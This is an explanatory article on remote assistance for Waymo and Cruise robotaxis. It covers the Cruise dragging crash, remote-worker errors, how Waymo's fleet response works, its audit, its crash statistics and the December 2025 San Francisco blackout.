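Waymo expanded faster in central Phoenix, where no commission had to vote on fares. In 2022 it began carrying passengers there without a safety driver, starting with its own employees, then invited riders and then the general public. In 2023 it connected the downtown zone to the one around Chandler. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) puts Waymo's driverless mileage in Phoenix at 74,000 miles in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024, about 280 times as many.

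In Los Angeles, Waymo employees took the first driverless rides in early 2023. That autumn, Waymo gave invited members of the public free rides as it moved the service from one neighborhood to another. Approval to charge fares took longer. On January 11, 2024, the DMV approved a larger operating area that included Los Angeles, and on January 19 Waymo sent the CPUC an updated passenger safety plan, *Advice Letter 0002* (2024). The commission accepted it on March 1.

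Published dates for these launches differ because people count different stages as the start. IIHS dates public service to 2022 in San Francisco and 2023 in Los Angeles, when Waymo's driverless rides in those cities were free and limited to invited riders.

### What became known about Cruise

On October 2, 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Then it pulled toward the curb with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

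The car alerted Cruise's remote assistance center in Arizona, perhaps 700 or 800 miles away, but the car had misdiagnosed the crash and didn't wait for an answer. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), the remote staff connected when the car was already partway through pulling over. Advisers who only respond to requests can't prevent a mistake when the software is confident and acts immediately.

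The DMV suspended Cruise's permit and accused it of misrepresenting safety information, which Cruise denied. Cruise then took its cars off the road nationwide. Figures about its remote staff became public for the first time while the company was under scrutiny.

The New York Times' *G.M.’s Cruise Moved Fast in the Driverless Race. It Got Ugly* (2023), which cited two people familiar with Cruise's operations, reported that the company had 400 cars and 1.5 operations workers for each, and that workers intervened every 2.5 to five miles. The passage, quoted in Nexa (2023), said workers did something "to remotely control a car" after the car signaled a problem.

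Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, replied on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, that the cars were "being remotely assisted (RA) 2-4% of the time on average" in complex city driving. He considered this low enough that there wasn't "a huge cost benefit to optimizing much further", particularly since it was useful to have people review some situations. Gizmodo headlined its article *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles*. According to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*, Cruise told CNBC that it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, and that the assistants supplied "wayfinding intel" but did not steer.

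These numbers fit together fairly well, though they seem contradictory. If the cars averaged 15 miles an hour, a request every 2.5 to five miles would mean one every 10 to 20 minutes. For requests to take up 2 to 4 percent of the time, each session would have to last between 12 and 48 seconds. An assistant responsible for 15 to 20 cars would then be busy for 30 to 80 percent of a shift. One person could do that, though the upper end would be demanding.

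The two staffing figures measure different things. With one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, a fleet of 400 needs 20 to 27 assistants at a time, or perhaps 80 to 135 employees to cover every shift. The Times' figure of 1.5 workers per car implies about 600 workers. The rest presumably charged, cleaned, repaired and recovered the cars. So some readers were wrong to conclude that Cruise had replaced each driver with more than one remote driver, though it is fair to say that Cruise still used a large workforce to run its driverless cars.

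Raj Rajkumar, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, was more pessimistic. In *Robotaxi companies have a serious trust issue*, Hawkins quotes him as saying that each driverless car might now need a remote operator who probably earned more than a cab driver. One operator per car would certainly ruin the business, but Cruise had far fewer operators than that. Bryan Reimer, a research scientist at MIT, said that until remote assistance disappears, the industry has "a highly automated system with periodic human intervention" rather than the autonomous service it promised.

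Vogt said that at 2 to 4 percent there was little financial reason to reduce remote help further, although many people had assumed that companies would cut it toward zero as the software improved. Two weeks later he had left the company. Fortune (2023) noted that he posted his plans without mentioning the October crash.

None of this was evidence about Waymo's software, which might have needed help far less often. Waymo had removed its safety drivers more slowly than Cruise and published much more about its crashes. But its remote operation had the same basic design, so anyone who learned that Cruise's cars requested help every few miles would naturally want to know Waymo's figure.

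Waymo had no obligation to disclose how often its cars received remote assistance. As Hawkins pointed out, California required companies to report their mileage, number of vehicles and "disengagements" (when a car leaves automated mode during testing), but not their rate of remote assistance. Arizona and Texas required almost nothing. The crash statistics that Waymo published voluntarily didn't show the rate either, since a car may need help a hundred times without hitting anything. In 2026, Senator Markey's office found that every company it had asked, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often its remote staff intervened.

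Hawkins also quoted the investor Reilly Brennan, who argues that robotaxi companies succeed individually but that the public treats one company's failure as a failure of them all. That may be unfair to Waymo, but Waymo keeps its own figure private, so it can't complain much when people use its competitor's.

### A red light in San Francisco, January 2024

Two months after Vogt's comment, one of Waymo's remote workers made a more dangerous mistake than the one in Chandler. The basic facts come from an incident report that Waymo had to file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of vehicle safety.

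One January morning in San Francisco, a northbound driverless Jaguar with a passenger aboard started forward from a stop while the light was red. As it entered the intersection, it detected an eastbound moped and braked. The moped's rider also braked, fell on the wet road and slid to a stop in front of the Jaguar, which was stationary by then. According to NHTSA (2024), the car touched neither the rider nor the moped, and no injuries were reported. Waymo filed the report because the passenger said the moped might have been damaged.

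The public version of this account, with the street names blacked out, doesn't explain why the car moved. It states that the automated driving system was engaged and lists the type of driver or operator as "None". A reader would conclude that the software ran the light unaided.

The explanation emerged by late March, when Templeton wrote on 4brad that a remote worker's mistake had caused a serious Waymo incident. Koopman, citing a Forbes article, describes the same event in stronger terms, saying that the car proceeded on "an incorrect command". He infers that the remote staff's job includes helping a car decide what color a traffic light is. The car's exact query and the worker's reply haven't been made public. The query may have been about the light, or it may have been about whether the car could go, with the worker overlooking the light and replying yes.

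Either way, the car accepted the human's input that it could enter the intersection, but it kept watching for traffic. It detected the moped and stopped by itself, which supports Waymo's description of the system.

But the car braked too late to keep the rider from falling. Waymo defends remote advice by saying that the software checks every suggestion against its own sensors. That works well for solid objects, but a red light requires a driver to stay out of the intersection before there is anything to avoid. If the car requested help because it couldn't read the signal, it had no independent reading to check the answer against. In that case, the human decided whether the car should enter the intersection, and the software could only limit the consequences.

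Koopman concludes more broadly that the test should be whether a remote worker's decision can hurt somebody, not whether the worker has a steering wheel. The January incident clearly meets that test, and the Chandler incident barely does. SAE International's definitions don't include this test, so a remote worker could be giving assistance under the standard and still cause a crash.

Traffic law offered the moped rider little help. That February, Electrek reported that California police could ticket only a human for a moving violation, so a driverless car could get a parking ticket but not one for running a red light. Koopman wants the manufacturer to be held responsible for negligent driving whenever the software is engaged, even if the software was following bad advice. He argues against blaming the remote worker, who would have a limited view of the scene and little time to understand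 it, and who could end up being punished for the company's design.

Both errors became public more or less by chance. The passenger in Chandler happened to be filming for an audience, and outside reporters found the cause that was missing from the public report on the San Francisco error. Waymo has published no count of wrong answers by fleet response, so it is hard to judge from two known cases in three years how common they were. Another case came to light after a remote worker's error sent a Waymo past a stopped school bus in Austin in January 2026 (Hernández Dalas, 2026, *Waymo robotaxi fails to stop for school bus in Austin Texas*).

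## How fleet response works

Waymo has given two detailed accounts of how its remote staff work. In May 2024, four months after the red-light error in San Francisco, it published an explainer about the tools fleet response uses and the answers it gives. McNamara's letter to Senator Markey, dated February 17, 2026, added details about how requests reach the staff, how long answers take and how Waymo trains the staff. Both accounts describe how the system should work, and it did not work that way in the Chandler and San Francisco errors.

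### One request from start to finish

Suppose a Waymo comes up behind a delivery truck stopped at an angle across the lane. The software detects the truck but can't determine whether it is parked or about to reverse, so the car sends a request to fleet response. According to McNamara, cars do this whenever extra context might help, "even if the ADS can confidently proceed". Agents don't watch particular cars for trouble, so the request doesn't depend on anyone at Waymo noticing the truck first.

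According to Waymo's explainer, the car keeps driving itself while the request is open. It may slow down, stop behind the truck, or carry on if the truck moves away.

Some requests do hold the car in place. In a January 2026 filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) said that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from fleet response before going. The car then waits at the intersection until someone answers, which Waymo says usually happens promptly.

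Waymo then assigns the request to an agent, and only the letter describes how. The request goes to an available agent who is certified for that type of request. An agent who has qualified only to check whether the last passenger left a mess won't receive a question about how to get around a truck. Waymo enforces this through software that limits each agent's account to the tools that agent has qualified to use, and agents can't change those permissions.

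The agent studies the scene and replies. The car compares the reply with what its sensors currently detect, then uses or rejects it. McNamara wrote that Waymo designed the software to reject an unsafe path, and that the company checks this in every software release. Once the car is moving again, the agent returns to what Waymo calls the "work assignment pool", and the next request may come from a car in another city.

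Pooling agents this way uses their time efficiently. But a car that requests help twice in five minutes may be assigned two different agents, and the second has to find out what the first one said. Poor communication between Waymo's staff seems to have prolonged the 2021 incident in Chandler, though those staff were on separate teams.

Cars resolve most of their requests before an agent replies. McNamara put the share at "a vast majority," and the explainer uses nearly the same wording. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a passenger safety plan filed with the commission three weeks before McNamara's letter, claims only "a majority" during everyday driving. The difference could be large. Agents would have to settle 450 of every 1,000 requests if cars resolved 55 percent, but 50 if cars resolved 95 percent.

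Cars send many questions that they can answer themselves, because a reply takes several seconds. A car that asks early loses less time if the truck turns out to be parked, and if the truck drives off, the question no longer matters. McNamara argued that the raw number of requests is therefore a poor measure of how well the software drives. That seems right, but the number of requests that people had to settle would be a better measure, and the letter doesn't give that either.

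McNamara also called it "a helpful safety redundancy" for cars to request human input even when their confidence is high. A second opinion improves safety only if it arrives before the car acts, as it does when a car waits for an answer at a traffic light that is out. By McNamara's account, the answer usually arrives later.

Waymo may not know exactly how often its cars need human help. In the January filing, it told the commission that when a car stops for two minutes or more and receives remote help, only an expert reviewing that stop could say for certain whether the help was necessary.

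### What the agent sees

According to the explainer, agents can watch live video from the car's exterior cameras, next to a three-dimensional graphic of everything the car perceives around it. They can also rewind the video.

The graphic lets the agent compare the street with the software's version of it. If a cable lies across the road in the video but is missing from the graphic, the car probably hasn't detected it. Rewinding helps because the agent joins late. A van that parked an hour ago looks just like one that stopped two seconds ago to let somebody cross, and the earlier footage may show which it is.

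The agent sees only what the car's sensors pick up, so if a bus blocks the cameras' view of a crosswalk, the agent can't see it either. Waymo doesn't mention giving agents sound from the street, which could help them notice a siren around the corner. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that its tool lets remote staff follow what the car "sees, hears", and plans to do next.

McNamara listed checks on the cabin's occupancy and cleanliness among fleet response's simplest tasks, and the safety plan mentions using interior cameras to look for dirt and lost property. Another competitor, Motional, gives its remote staff no view of the cabin.

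### From a cleanliness check to a new path

McNamara wrote that the agents' tasks "exist on a spectrum of complexity", from checking the cabin to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The explainer describes the tasks in between, and the table orders them by how much they affect the car's route.

| Input | What the agent does | What the software still does | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabin check | Reports whether anyone is in the car, or whether it is dirty | All of the driving | McNamara |
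| Answer about the scene | Confirms a fact, such as which lane a row of cones closes | Chooses the route, timing and speed | Waymo's explainer |
| Lane closure | Marks a lane as closed | Finds a way around it | Waymo's explainer |
| Lane request | Requests that the car use a particular lane | Decides when and how to change lanes | Waymo's explainer |
| Proposed path | Suggests a path for the car to follow | Decides whether and when the path is safe, then steers and brakes | Waymo's explainer and McNamara |

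Waymo acknowledges that the last three inputs influence the car's path. It calls marking a lane closed an indirect influence and the other two explicit. It reserves proposed paths for the most complex situations.

The table does not rank the inputs by danger. A simple answer can be more dangerous than a proposed path, because the car can check a path for obstacles before and while driving it. A "yes" at a dark traffic light affects the route much less, but it may determine whether the car enters an intersection. The agent's mistake at the red light in January 2024 was probably of this kind.

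In the explainer's most complicated example, a Waymo is in a truck's way on a narrow, blocked street without enough room for both. The car could make space by using a private driveway, which Waymo's cars don't normally do. An agent guides it so that the truck can get through.

McNamara described a video from the explainer that seems to show the same scene. The agent suggests a route, but the software detects a cyclist who will soon be in the way, so the car waits. When the road is clear, the car backs up to make space. The agent then suggests that it rejoin the road, and it does.

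Waymo uses this video to show that the car makes the final decision, and it clearly did so with the cyclist, whom the agent may never have noticed. But the agent also got the car to do something it would normally avoid. The agent was giving permission, which is more than "information" suggests. The software could check whether the driveway was empty, but it couldn't judge from its sensors whether the owner would mind.

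AutoVision News recounts a similar example from the industry's 2023 best practice guidance. Road workers have sprayed temporary lines that lead onto the shoulder, where the car isn't normally allowed to drive. The car detects the lines and sends a request to a remote assistant before following them. The assistant looks at the pictures and confirms that the car may follow the lines. In both examples, the person judges whether an exception to the usual rules is reasonable, and the software then drives the car without hitting anything.

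That division of labor works fairly well because people are good at guessing what a road crew meant, and software doesn't get distracted while reversing. It works badly if the person wrongly grants an exception, because the software may then be checking for obstacles along a route the car shouldn't take.

### Why an answer can take seconds

McNamara said the median one-way latency, the time information takes to travel between the car and the agent, is about 150 milliseconds for Waymo's centers in the United States and 250 for those abroad, which are in the Philippines. Finding an agent, studying the scene and entering a reply all take more time. McNamara said the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, without giving a number.

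Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a public summary released the same day, described the connection as fast as the blink of an eye. According to McNamara, a blink lasts 100 to 400 milliseconds. The comparison is fair for one direction, but the pictures have to reach the agent and the reply has to come back, which would take about 300 milliseconds from a domestic center and 500 from an overseas one. These are also medians, so half of all transmissions take longer. Markey had also asked for the worst case, but McNamara didn't give it.

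These delays would matter a great deal if Waymo's staff drove the cars over the same connection. The typical domestic round trip takes 300 milliseconds, a delay that Markey's office cited as a danger in remote driving. During an overseas round trip, a car at 30 miles an hour would travel 22 feet, and the remote driver's reaction time would add to that distance.

According to *Guiding, not Driving* (2025), a study of an interface for giving cars commands instead of steering them, remote drivers, who watch the road on screens, have difficulty judging speed, acceleration and depth, and don't hear the sounds a driver in the car would.

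Delay matters less when a remote human advises the car than when one drives it, because the car does its own braking. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote control at road works, says that leaving speed and braking to the car removes or greatly reduces many of the safety problems caused by delay. The study gives this as its reason for concentrating on remote assistance but did not measure it. The reasoning is still convincing, provided that the software brakes when it should.

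McNamara also told Markey that physical distance matters much less than the route data takes through the network. Waymo's two US sites are over 1,000 miles apart and have the same latency to the cars. Markey's office replied that Waymo's own figures show significantly higher latency overseas. The difference is 200 milliseconds per round trip, which would add only 4 percent to a five-second answer. The office also raised the concern that longer connections may suffer more disruptions. That concern is harder to dismiss, and Waymo's median latencies don't address it.

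A bigger problem is that the answer may be out of date when it arrives. A pedestrian can walk about 20 feet in five seconds, so a path that was clear when the agent looked may no longer be clear. The car therefore has to recheck the suggestion as it moves. This should work for pedestrians and cyclists, but less well for a traffic light that the car can't read.

### When the connection or the answer fails

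If the connection is slow, agents have instructions to escalate the problem. A car that can't keep a stable link should look for a safe place to pull over, and McNamara wrote that it can drive there without contact with fleet response. If a whole center goes down, Waymo's system automatically moves the work to another center. The company encrypts the link and requires agents to log in from company devices with hardware-backed two-factor authentication.

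After a collision, an alert should reach Waymo's staff in about 100 milliseconds so that they can confirm what happened. The car is supposed to pull over whether or not they do. This is usually sensible, since a car stopped in traffic may cause a second crash. But the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in October 2023 was also pulling over after a crash without waiting for staff to respond. Waymo's software may be much better than Cruise's was at recognizing that a person is under the car, but McNamara's letter doesn't discuss that case.

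None of these backups helps when the connection works but nobody is free to answer. If a hundred cars send questions at once, some will have to wait, and those that can't move without an answer will block the road. Zoox told Markey that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, reduces the number of robotaxis available. Interiano wrote that Aurora requires a truck to remain safe if nobody responds to its request, for whatever reason, and that the truck might, for instance, pull off the freeway. Both approaches are easier to apply to one car or truck than to a large fleet that has already stopped at intersections.

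### Collisions, police and flat tires

The Event Response Team consists of Waymo's most senior and experienced agents, who all work in the United States. McNamara wrote that they respond to collisions, talk to police and riders, collect data for reports to regulators, and arrange towing. According to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026), the team exists mainly to resolve such events.

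Waymo's fullest account of how its teams share the work is its California safety plan. Under the plan, a car that detects a possible collision immediately alerts the operations teams. Someone speaks to the riders and calls 911 if anyone needs medical help. An agent looks through the cameras to find out why the trip stopped and, if the car can still drive, helps it get away from an obstruction or make a multi-point turn.

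Agents can also play recorded messages through the car's outside speakers. One is "I'm planning to move but need more space. Can you back up please?" and another is a warning that the authorities are on their way. The car can play some messages by itself.

A police officer can talk to the Event Response Team through the speakers inside the car, or scan a code on the window to reach a hotline. If the officer needs to move the car, the team can authorize a switch to manual mode so the officer can drive it. The team also has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour. Waymo said in February 2026 that it had used this tool only in training.

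Rider Support, a separate team from fleet response, talks to passengers and typically answers calls and chats within a minute. Its agents can end a trip early, which makes the car pull over, and can pass serious problems to the Event Response Team. A passenger who presses the help button therefore doesn't normally reach the fleet response agent who is advising the car.

When remote help isn't enough, Waymo sends roadside assistance. Waymo says on its help page for riders that a crew arrives within a few minutes and parks nearby. A worker in a yellow safety vest unlocks the doors from outside, gets into the driver's seat and drives the passenger to the destination. Waymo calls these workers "autonomous specialists", which is also one of its names for safety drivers.

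Waymo also says on the help page that it monitors "all of our active cars". McNamara told Markey that remote agents do not continuously monitor a vehicle or a set of vehicles. Both statements can be true, because Waymo's systems can track where every car is and whether it has stopped without an agent watching the road ahead of any of them. Still, a rider who reads the help page could easily believe that somebody is watching for hazards during the trip.

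Roadside crews are the slowest and probably the most expensive form of help, since a crew has to be nearby and can rescue only one car at a time. Good guidance from an agent can avoid the need for a crew, but a wrong answer can create it, as happened in Chandler.

### Hiring, training and recertification

Nearly all public information about how Waymo trains and checks its agents comes from McNamara's letter. Applicants need a driver's license and at least five years with a clean driving record. They undergo a criminal background check, a drug test, and assessments of color vision and spatial recognition. The last two make sense because agents have to tell a red cone from an orange barrel on a screen and judge whether a car will fit past it.

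Waymo keeps testing its agents for drugs and alcohol after hiring them, choosing a random 45 percent every three months. If it draws a fresh sample each time, about 9 percent of agents would go a full year without a test.

Training starts with lectures on what the automated system can and can't do. Trainees then watch experienced agents, practice on recordings of real events in a simulator, and work with the live tools under supervision. An instructor evaluates them at each level. They must pass a certification test for each type of request before they can answer requests of that type from real cars. Every agent goes through recertification training every six months. McNamara didn't say how long the initial training takes or how many people fail. Motional, for comparison, wrote that its program lasts about 60 days.

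Waymo measures how often agents are right and how long they take. An agent who spends ten more seconds rewinding the video may give a better answer but score worse on speed and hold up traffic. The letter doesn't say how Waymo weighs accuracy against speed. Team leads review a sample of each agent's work in monthly coaching sessions.

An agent who makes a mistake immediately loses certification and must complete remedial training before returning to live work. This probably keeps some unreliable agents off live work, but it may also lead agents to see an error as a personal failing even when a confusing screen or a badly worded question contributed to it. Interiano wrote that Aurora investigates how an error occurred and may change its tools or processes in response. Waymo may do that too, since it logs every interaction and regularly audits the logs, but McNamara mentioned only the consequences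 for the agent.

The shifts McNamara gave as examples last nine hours, and one runs from 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. Agents who feel tired can log out at any time, and the system stops sending them requests until they return. This is easy to arrange when each task lasts only seconds, but it relies on agents to notice their own fatigue and feel free to log out. May Mobility, a smaller company, requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked.

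### The TÜV SÜD audit

In November 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its remote assistance program. The work took several months and also covered how Waymo manages its safety case, the formal argument that its cars are safe enough to run without a driver. TÜV SÜD had previously evaluated Waymo's program for police and firefighters.

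For the remote assistance audit, TÜV SÜD reviewed how Waymo trains its agents and applies its policies, and spent several days observing operations on site. McNamara's letter includes details missing from the announcement. The auditors visited one facility, although Waymo had four by the time of the letter. They also examined cybersecurity and whether the agents' activities met the definition of remote assistance rather than remote driving. They concluded that Waymo's policies and practices followed AVSC's 2023 best practice.

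The audit is useful evidence because TÜV SÜD's staff watched the agents at work, which hardly anyone outside Waymo has done. If the agents were steering cars with joysticks, Waymo would have had trouble hiding it for several days. McNamara wrote that, to Waymo's knowledge, no other company had undergone such an audit.

The result also depends on the standard the auditors used. AVSC's 25-page best practice mainly defines remote assistance and only "makes suggestions" about training. A company could follow all of it and still give too many wrong answers.

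Waymo also had a say in the standard. AVSC publishes a best practice only when all its members agree, according to SAE Update (2024), and Waymo was already a member when this one came out. Presentation slides by Waymo's Trent Victor list "Co-author for AVSC RA Definitions" among Victor's work on standards. Waymo's involvement is not improper, since the people who run remote assistance know the most about it, but it is less surprising as a result that Waymo's practice was found to fit the industry's definition.

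AVSC published more specific guidance, a best practice for training, qualifying and assessing remote assistants, on August 25, 2026. That was nine months after Waymo announced the audit, so TÜV SÜD couldn't have used the finished version.

A company that commissions an audit can usually choose the auditor, the scope and the timing, so TÜV SÜD's audit covered what Waymo wanted examined, mainly whether it has sound procedures and follows them. The findings may still be accurate, and TÜV SÜD has a reputation to protect. Waymo's announcement doesn't give an error rate, response times or the number of sessions the auditors observed. Two months after the announcement, a remote worker's error sent a Waymo past a stopped school bus in Austin. That one mistake doesn't refute the audit, which examined procedures and can't show how often such mistakes happen.

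## Rapid growth and the San Francisco power cut, 2024 to 2025

The procedures that TÜV SÜD audited had to support a fast-growing fleet. In September 2024 Waymo had about 300 cars in each of its two main markets, San Francisco and Phoenix, according to The Verge Today. By February 2026 it had over 3,000 in all. The extra miles allowed a much better comparison with human drivers. But in a bigger fleet more cars can need help at once, and a power cut in San Francisco caused this on December 20, 2025.

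### More cities, more rides and the first freeways

Waymo opened to everyone in Los Angeles in November 2024, five months after it did so in San Francisco. It began carrying the public in Austin in March 2025 and in Atlanta that June, both through Uber's app. By June 2024 its driverless cars had covered 855,000 miles in Los Angeles and 14,000 in Austin. By June 2026 the totals were 67.1 million in Los Angeles and 21.1 million in Austin.

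Waymo's rides grew from 10,000 a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, doubling about every five months. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*, which gives these figures, projected that Waymo would probably reach a million a week by early 2026 at that pace. In February 2026 it was providing a little over 400,000. Waymo was adding roughly 15,000 weekly rides each month, up from about 10,000, but its percentage growth had slowed a lot. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported 14 million rides and over 100 million miles for 2025, and a plan to operate in more than two dozen cities by the end of 2026.

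In November 2025 Waymo began taking public riders on freeways around Phoenix, Los Angeles and San Francisco. Five years earlier, its driverless cars in Chandler had kept to roads with limits of 45 miles per hour or less. Fleet response is less useful on freeways because a car that stops in its lane to wait for an answer, a nuisance on a city street, is a serious danger there. A year after the launch, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways following a series of safety incidents, according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026).

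### Crashes with nobody in the driver's seat

When Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020, it had driven 65,000 miles around Phoenix without a driver, too few to compare with human driving. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, is the most recent peer-reviewed comparison and covers 56.7 million miles. They sorted crashes into 11 types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo summarizes the results as 96 percent fewer intersection crashes with injuries, 92 percent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, and 82 percent fewer for both cyclists and motorcyclists.

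Waymo has since applied the same method to 271.3 million driverless miles, through June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. The rate of crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle was also 82 percent lower.

Waymo's researchers base their benchmark for human drivers on police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaving out freeways. Crashes are more common in dense neighborhoods, so they weight each part of a county by how much Waymo drives there. They then raise the injury rate, because people don't report about 32 percent of injury crashes to the police, while Waymo has to report all of its own.

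Waymo concedes that this national estimate of unreported crashes may not apply to the cities where it operates. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74 percent.

The table compares Waymo's injury crashes, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The ranges include chance variation in the Waymo counts but not uncertainty in the human numbers, so the real uncertainty is somewhat wider.

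| Type of injury crash | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90–99.7% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% | 69–91% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Secondary, following an earlier impact | 55 | 23 | 59% | 37–73% |
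| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

Rear-end crashes fell the least and now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. This fits the 2020 data, in which even a trained safety driver could do almost nothing to avoid being hit from behind.

Serious injuries are rarer, so the estimate is less certain. Waymo reports 95 percent fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, or about 3 instead of 58. By the same calculation, the true reduction probably lies between 85 and 99 percent. Kusano and colleagues had estimated a reduction of 85 percent, and Waymo reported 92 percent in an update covering 170 million miles. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because its cars haven't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison.

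The average human driver is also a fairly low standard, since the benchmark includes people who were drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Waymo says it can't calculate a local crash rate for sober drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. The benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day either. Another objection is that Waymo's cars often drive with nobody inside to hurt. Waymo has a good answer, which is that airbags go off in empty cars too, and airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. Hawkins reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates still consider the data incomplete.

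*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for driverless cars and human drivers, which doesn't require mileage data. It uses reports from every company that files them with the federal regulator. The comparison can't establish whether driverless cars crash less often, but the results are consistent with especially large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes.

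All these figures measure the cars and their remote staff together. Waymo acknowledges that remote assistance has been part of the design from the beginning and helped it grow safely. In 2020, Schwall and colleagues simulated what the cars would have done without their safety drivers, but Waymo has published no similar estimate for fleet response. Most of the safety probably comes from the software, since an answer from fleet response usually comes too late to prevent a collision. But a car that stops and requests help may avoid a dangerous situation, and nobody outside Waymo can tell how often that happens.

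The comparison also leaves out harm that occurs without contact with the Waymo, because police data generally do. The moped rider who fell in front of a Waymo in January 2024 would not have counted, even if the rider had broken a leg, because the car touched neither the rider nor the moped. Delays to ambulances held up by a Waymo are also left out.

### Dark traffic lights

On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of San Francisco. The utility, Pacific Gas and Electric, said the outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later, according to Smart Cities Dive. Traffic lights went out across much of the city.

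Waymo's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). At some lights, though, the cars waited for fleet response to confirm that they could go. Waymo had introduced this check "out of an abundance of caution" in its early days, and says the check had worked in smaller outages.

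The check had a reasonable purpose, since other drivers may not take turns at an intersection where the traffic lights are out, and a police officer may be directing traffic by hand.

Waymo told the state commission that this caused no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars waited at dark intersections. Waymo suspended rides at 5:55 p.m. and worked to park the cars or return them to their depots. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

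At a city hearing on March 2, 2026, which The Voice of San Francisco covered, Waymo's Chinmay Jain attributed the surge to the scale of the blackout as it continued into the evening and to the cars' caution at dark traffic lights. He didn't explain why the surge came at 5 p.m. The sun had just set, which may have made the intersections harder for the cars to interpret.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos spent some time in the affected area, more cars than the company had in San Francisco and Phoenix combined 15 months earlier. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that met the state's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In over 96 percent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest someone had to go and move it.

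At most 829 different Waymos stalled, some of them more than once. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county transportation authority, both put the number at more than 1,500, but this confuses stops with cars. Waymo hasn't published the exact number of cars or how long the stops lasted. It says the 1,593 stops include some for ordinary reasons, such as a traffic jam.

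At first, Waymo withheld even these figures. It claimed confidentiality at a hearing on January 9, the day Axios published *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It disclosed the figures three weeks later and called the disclosure voluntary.

### Two hundred questions at once

An example with invented numbers shows how a rarely used remote service can fail quickly. Suppose 400 driverless cars each need an answer from a remote agent once every two hours, and each answer takes 30 seconds. Two agents could handle the average of 200 requests an hour, so a cautious company might put five on duty.

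On an ordinary day, cars need help for unrelated reasons, such as stopping behind a delivery truck or reaching a row of cones. The five agents are then idle two-thirds of the time. According to the standard formula for call centers, about 3 percent of the cars wait for a free agent, and those cars wait nine seconds on average.

If the power then fails and 200 of the cars stop at dark traffic lights at the same moment, each sending one request, the agents receive as many requests at once as they did over the whole ordinary hour. Five agents can answer only ten a minute, so the last car waits 20 minutes and about 180 cars wait at least two.

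If the power stays off, each car soon reaches another dark light. If this takes three minutes and every dark light prompts a new question, about 30 cars are moving at any time and 170 are standing still, because the agents still release only ten cars a minute. Each answer now takes about 17 minutes to arrive, until the lights come back on or the company removes the cars. The delays would be worse on real streets, because a stopped car also blocks the ones behind it.

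To keep up, the company would need about 29 agents instead of five, and most of them would have nothing to do on a normal day. Alternatively, it could have the cars request help less often. If they did so at only one in eight dark traffic lights, five agents could handle the requests.

Adding staff in proportion to the fleet doesn't solve the problem. If a power cut stops half of an 800-car fleet with ten agents, the last car still waits 20 minutes, as it would with half as many cars and agents, but twice as many cars block the streets.

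Waymo's real numbers differed from those in the example. It told the March hearing that it had about 70 remote assistants for the whole country, and its cars crossed many dark lights without requesting help. But its description of a "concentrated spike" in requests followed by a "backlog" fits the example, which may also explain why a quiet afternoon could turn into gridlock within an hour. Once requests arrive faster than assistants can answer them, the queue grows every minute.

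According to Fortune, Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure" because too many cars needed help at once. That seems right, since it was defensible for each car to wait, and only Waymo could have foreseen that hundreds might wait at the same time.

### The ambulance, the fire engines and the hotline

SFMTA and the city's police, fire and emergency departments described the same day in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). According to their records, the trouble began earlier than Waymo says. When firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m., a Waymo was blocking traffic, and they had to move it to make room for more engines. That was almost three hours before the surge in requests, though the car may have stopped for some other reason.

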